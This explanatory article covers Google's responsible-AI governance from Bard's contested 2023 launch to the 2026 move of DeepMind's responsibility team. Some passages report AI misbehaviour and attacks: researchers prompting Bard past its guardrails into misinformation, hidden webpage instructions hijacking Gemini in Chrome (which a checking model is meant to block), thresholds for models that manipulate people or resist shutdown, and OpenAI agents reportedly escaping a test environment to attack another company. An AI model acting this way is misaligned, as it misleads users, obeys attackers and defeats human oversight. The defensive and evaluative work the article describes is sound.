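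Google later described the process as much more thorough than the employees had. In mid-2023, it said in *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* that it applied ethics reviews to its own AI products and that generative AI was "no exception". By the end of the year, it said it reviewed every generative AI project. Bard did get a review, but the employees may have been describing an earlier practice that Google tightened afterward.

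### What the word "experiment" changed

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an experiment. Gennai also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers should not advise on whether to proceed. She later defended her decision by saying that Bard was a preview and that the usual review steps were not typical for demos. Her reasoning is hard to reconcile with the review council's 2021 ruling, which, as Google described it, required a full review before the launch of a language model and made no exception for experiments.

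Google did limit Bard's release. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) announced that people in the United States and Britain could sign up, and that Google would cap the number of exchanges in a conversation. A small release exposes fewer people to harm and is easier to reverse. Google told the Times that it had made the launch a limited experiment because of its internal debates, so the objections may have had some effect even though the reviewers didn't get what they asked for.

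Another serious argument for release is that a company can't find all of a chatbot's faults in-house. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that two years of public feedback had given OpenAI a real advantage. But an experiment should have a result that would end it. Hsiao and Collins asked for feedback and promised more countries and languages, without saying what would make Google withdraw Bard or delay its expansion. By the autumn Google had extended Bard to 40 languages and was still calling it an experiment. The case for a lighter review depends on Bard having few users, so it weakens as the number grows.

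### Did the safeguards answer the objections?

Google gave its fullest account of the safeguards on 1 November 2023, in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI by Tulsee Doshi, head of product at Croak's centre (Doshi, 2023, *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*). Doshi wrote that hundreds of employees from varied backgrounds had volunteered before the release to try to make Bard break Google's policies. Bard also had buttons for rating its answers, links for reporting problems, and a "Google It" button that suggested searches for checking a factual claim. In its report on the year, Google added that it told users in the product to double-check Bard's answers, and in the privacy notice not to rely on Bard for medical, legal or financial advice.

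The safeguards addressed emotional attachment more than any other concern. Testers had found that Bard could come across as a person, so Google restricted its use of "I" statements, and the cap on exchanges made long, intimate conversations less likely. An early hands-on review published by Fortune (2023) found Bard deliberately tame most of the time, and tamer than Microsoft's chatbot, which had tried to persuade a reporter to divorce. Bard did declare its undying love in one draft of a sonnet, but such language is normal in that form.

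They did much less about false and dangerous answers, which were the reviewers' main objection. A warning and a search button leave the checking to users, who must first suspect a mistake, and Bard gave them little reason to. Hsiao and Collins admitted that it could state false information confidently, and showed it getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong. That mistake is harmless, but an equally confident mistake about scuba diving could be fatal. Filters could block some dangerous answers, but they have trouble catching wrong answers that look like ordinary advice.

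The filters also didn't reliably stop people who set out to misuse Bard. *With the right prompts Google’s Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) reports that two weeks after the release, a research group found that Bard produced misinformation on eight topics out of ten when given the right prompts. The group was testing deliberate misuse, so its result doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. Neither the Times nor Bloomberg described anyone injured by Bard's advice, but both were writing within weeks of the launch.

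The reviewers knew that Bard had safeguards when they advised against releasing it, so listing safeguards addresses their objection only if Google added something important afterwards. Google said that the review's recommendations led to extensive further testing before the first release. The reviewers submitted their evaluation in March and Google released Bard on March 21, which left less than three weeks for any testing based on that evaluation, although Google may also have acted on earlier recommendations. Google's published summary of the review lists the extra tests, disclaimers and feedback channels but does not mention that anyone recommended against the launch.

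## Who has run responsible AI at Google since 2024, and where does the work sit?

Since 2024, Google has divided responsible AI among Trust and Safety, Google DeepMind and global affairs (its division for legal, policy, lobbying and compliance work), and no single person has run it all. Most of Jen Gennai's reviewers went to Trust and Safety, whose vice-president in February 2026 was Laurie Richardson. Marian Croak's researchers went to Google DeepMind. A separate AI responsibility team of about 90 people, under Helen King, worked at Google DeepMind until September 2026, when Google moved it to global affairs.

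| Date | Who moved | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation team | Office of Compliance and Integrity, in global affairs |
| January 2024 | About 90% of the Responsible Innovation team | Trust and Safety |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 | AI responsibility team | Global affairs |

### How Google broke up Gennai's team

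In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team into its company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called the move a milestone and said it would give the team "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". The team was growing, and besides reviewing projects, it tested products for bias through a group called ProFair. Volunteers called Principles Pioneers helped by raising concerns about fairness and human rights, and their number grew from 75 to 423 in a year.

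The compliance office was part of global affairs, according to *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024). Gennai's reviewers therefore already worked in this lobbying and legal division when they objected to Bard in March 2023. Kent Walker, the division's president, had told the review council to fast-track AI projects.

In January 2024 Gennai left her post and Google split the team. Of its roughly 30 people, about 27 went to Trust and Safety and three stayed behind. Sara Tangdall, the lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, left for Salesforce the same month. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said the change would strengthen responsible innovation and extend it across the company, but he would not say who would now handle the reviews. *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, published by dig.watch, reports that employees questioned whether Google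 could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

Google's reason has some merit. Thirty people had carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, or about ten a week, and a larger department could share that load. Hundreds of other employees also worked on overseeing AI, as Chen points out, though Gennai's team was the most prominent and covered all of Google's core services. But Trust and Safety specializes in people who abuse Google's services, and some of the hardest cases under the AI Principles had involved no abuse. A bank that used a Google tool to score loan applicants, for example, would have been using it as intended. Reviewers in Trust and Safety may have less occasion to ask whether Google should build such a tool at all.

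It is also unclear whether the reviewers left the global affairs division. dig.watch places both Trust and Safety and the compliance office there, while Chen says this only of the compliance office. If dig.watch is right, the reviewers changed departments but stayed in global affairs.

Gennai did not respond to calls for comment on the split.

### Croak's researchers join the people who build the models

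On 18 April 2024, Sundar Pichai told employees in a note, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had formed Google DeepMind a year earlier from DeepMind and the Brain team, and was now concentrating all its model-building there. The laboratory makes Gemini, the family of models behind the chatbot formerly called Bard.

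Moving closer to the model developers could help researchers who had depended on persuading product teams to work with them. Researchers who work beside the developers can find a bias while a model is still in training and ask for different data. The disadvantage is that the researchers then work for the laboratory that wants to release the model.

Croak may not have moved with her researchers. Google later listed her as vice-president for human-centered AI and foundational machine learning, and foundational machine learning is one of the three areas that Pichai's note left to Google Research. Her title suggests that she stayed there and took on more general research, while others took over the work that Google had chosen her to represent publicly in 2021.

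Pichai also said that Google was standardizing the launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Common requirements would address one complaint employees made at the time of Bard, that ethics reviews were mostly voluntary. Pichai ended by warning all staff that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

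### The AI Principles lose their exclusions

On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote the rules that all these teams were supposed to apply. It replaced the seven objectives with three broad commitments to innovate boldly, develop and deploy AI responsibly, and make progress with others. It also dropped its promise not to pursue four kinds of application, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

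Parts of the old exclusions remain in softer form. Google says it will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It also promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The difference between the 2018 and 2025 rules matters most when a reviewer wants to refuse a request. Suppose an army asks for software that picks targets for drones. The reviewer could have turned it down under the 2018 rules because its main purpose was to injure people. Under the 2025 rules, the reviewer has to show that the risks are too great for the benefits, and the army will answer that the software saves its soldiers' lives. The reviewer might still win that argument.

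James Manyika, the senior vice-president who oversaw Google Research, and Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, defended the new rules in a blog post, *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. This argument supports dropping the ban on weapons, since a company that refuses all such work leaves it to others. It does much less to explain the change on surveillance, because Google could have worked with democratic armies and still promised not to break international norms on spying.

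Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from the Ethical AI team in 2021, told Bloomberg that the company was erasing the work of ethics researchers and activists. She expected Google to start deploying technology that could kill people.

Google later signed an AI deal with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, campaigned against it internally and then resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in to pressure, and that nobody evaluated a framework he had proposed. He made his case to Jeff Dean, Croak's former boss, over lunch, and finally wrote to the chief executive.

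Turner also says that Hassabis insisted the AI Principles "haven't changed". That is wrong about the text since 2018, because Google has removed the exclusions. Hassabis could defend the claim if he meant only the period after February 2025, or if he meant the values behind the text, though employees can't hold a company to values it no longer writes down.

### Who approves a launch now

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published that February, describes separate reviews for models and the products built on them. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Products go through a company-wide launch system, central risk reviews by experts, and other forums for particular kinds of applications.

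Google's Chrome browser shows why a product needs its own review. Google has begun to let Gemini carry out tasks for users in Chrome, such as moving through several websites. A malicious page could contain hidden instructions for the model to do something else. In Chrome, a second model checks each action Gemini proposes and blocks any that don't match what the user wanted. Chrome also limits the agent to data related to the task and requires the user to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. Testing Gemini alone could not show whether this is safe enough, because the danger depends on what the browser allows the model to do. Google does not say which safeguards came from reviewers and which the Chrome team had already planned.

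Google uses its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for severe risks from its models, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under the framework, Google tests whether models have reached thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which they could cause severe harm without added protections. One of the newer thresholds covers harmful manipulation, a model's ability to manipulate people systematically in conversation. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from outside organizations, including Apollo Research. It then published a report on why it considered the model safe to deploy.

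These concerns differ from those of Croak's centre, which mostly measured whether products worked fairly for different groups. They are also easier to set thresholds for than fairness, because testers can agree on whether a model completed a cyberattack.

Google has described the forum's power to approve a release more clearly than it had described the powers of Gennai's reviewers. However, the forum belongs to the laboratory that built the model. In its account of the forums, Google names no members and doesn't say how often they have refused a launch. The report also mentions an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The council advises on long-term risks and opportunities, so a reviewer worried about an imminent release could not appeal to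 it.

### The people in charge

In her foreword to the February 2026 report, Richardson wrote that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also means giving many people access to useful tools. She described a system in which automated attacks do much of the testing and human experts oversee the most advanced models. Gennai's reviewers had to consider a view much like hers, that holding back a product has downsides, under their 2022 framework. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which looks for unexpected ways to misuse the company's systems, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. That figure isn't comparable with the 500 reviews of 2023, because reviewers also have to decide what to do about the faults they find.

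At Google DeepMind, King chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) with Lila Ibrahim, who joined DeepMind in 2018 as its first chief operating officer. The RSC reviews research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, which makes it the lab's closest equivalent to Gennai's team. Google does not mention the RSC in the February 2026 account of launch forums. The council may have a smaller role in releases than the Launch Review forum, or it may advise teams earlier.

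King has been more closely involved in the rules for severe risks. In September 2025 she and her colleagues Four Flynn and Anca Dragan announced the threshold for harmful manipulation. They also extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct them or shut them down.

Tom Lue, a lawyer, connects Google DeepMind with the policy side of Google. He was DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, and later became a vice-president for global affairs responsible for frontier AI, the most capable models.

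### Why the 2026 transfer alarmed staff

The latest move came just after a leadership change at Google DeepMind. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), published on 5 August 2026, contains their messages to staff about the change. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and that Dean and several colleagues left to start a company in which Google will invest. Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic.

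Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that the AI responsibility team would leave DeepMind. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users.

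Staff told managers that they feared losing their independence and their view of what the Gemini developers were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* explains that with less access, they might not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that people inside the company worried about the team's ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. They had recent cause for concern, because that summer OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

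An imaginary case illustrates the fear about access. Developers give a new version of Gemini the ability to operate laboratory software. If the testers hear about it over lunch, they can check at once whether it makes the model more useful to somebody building a biological weapon. If they work in another division and hear about it a month later, they may have spent that month testing an outdated version.

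The move's effect on the team's independence is harder to judge. A team inside Google DeepMind depends on managers who want to release models, so leaving could in principle free it to deliver bad news. But global affairs has to deal with plaintiffs' lawyers and legislators, who could use a study showing that a chatbot makes lonely users lonelier. In 2020, Google researchers complained that company lawyers had softened the wording of a critical paper. The staff's worry about the new arrangement is reasonable even if nobody in global affairs has yet interfered with a study.

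King gave the team assurances about its remit, publication, computing and staffing. These cover much of what the researchers need, since they can't run large tests without computing power and unpublished studies have little public value. But access to developers also depends on everyday contact, which is hard to guarantee from another division.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety work, telling the Journal that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them to inform the safety of models and products. If Trust and Safety does belong to global affairs, this makes sense as a description of the new structure, because the transfer put King's team in the same division as Gennai's former reviewers. But it fits badly with Pichai's reason for moving Croak's researchers into Google DeepMind in 2024, which was to bring them closer to the models. Google has now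 given closeness as the reason for moving responsibility staff both into the laboratory and out of it, though it hasn't said how many of Croak's researchers later joined King's team, and some may still be at Google DeepMind.

### Since the transfer

On 16 September 2026 Google launched the DeepMind Institute, where researchers from inside and outside the company are meant to discuss the biggest questions about AGI. The institute also aims to make academic research accessible to the public, according to Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. It gives Google a new place to discuss risks in public, but that is separate work from testing a model before its release.

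In November The Washington Post reported a dispute over what Google DeepMind's staff in London may say. Many had signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee said the public deserved to know about AI's harms and often had no other way to find out.

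It is uncertain whether Google would enforce the clause, or legally could. Another employee thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" either way. The clause also makes an assurance about publication less useful, because a researcher who is free to publish a study of a chatbot's effects may still be afraid to tell a reporter that Google ignored the study.
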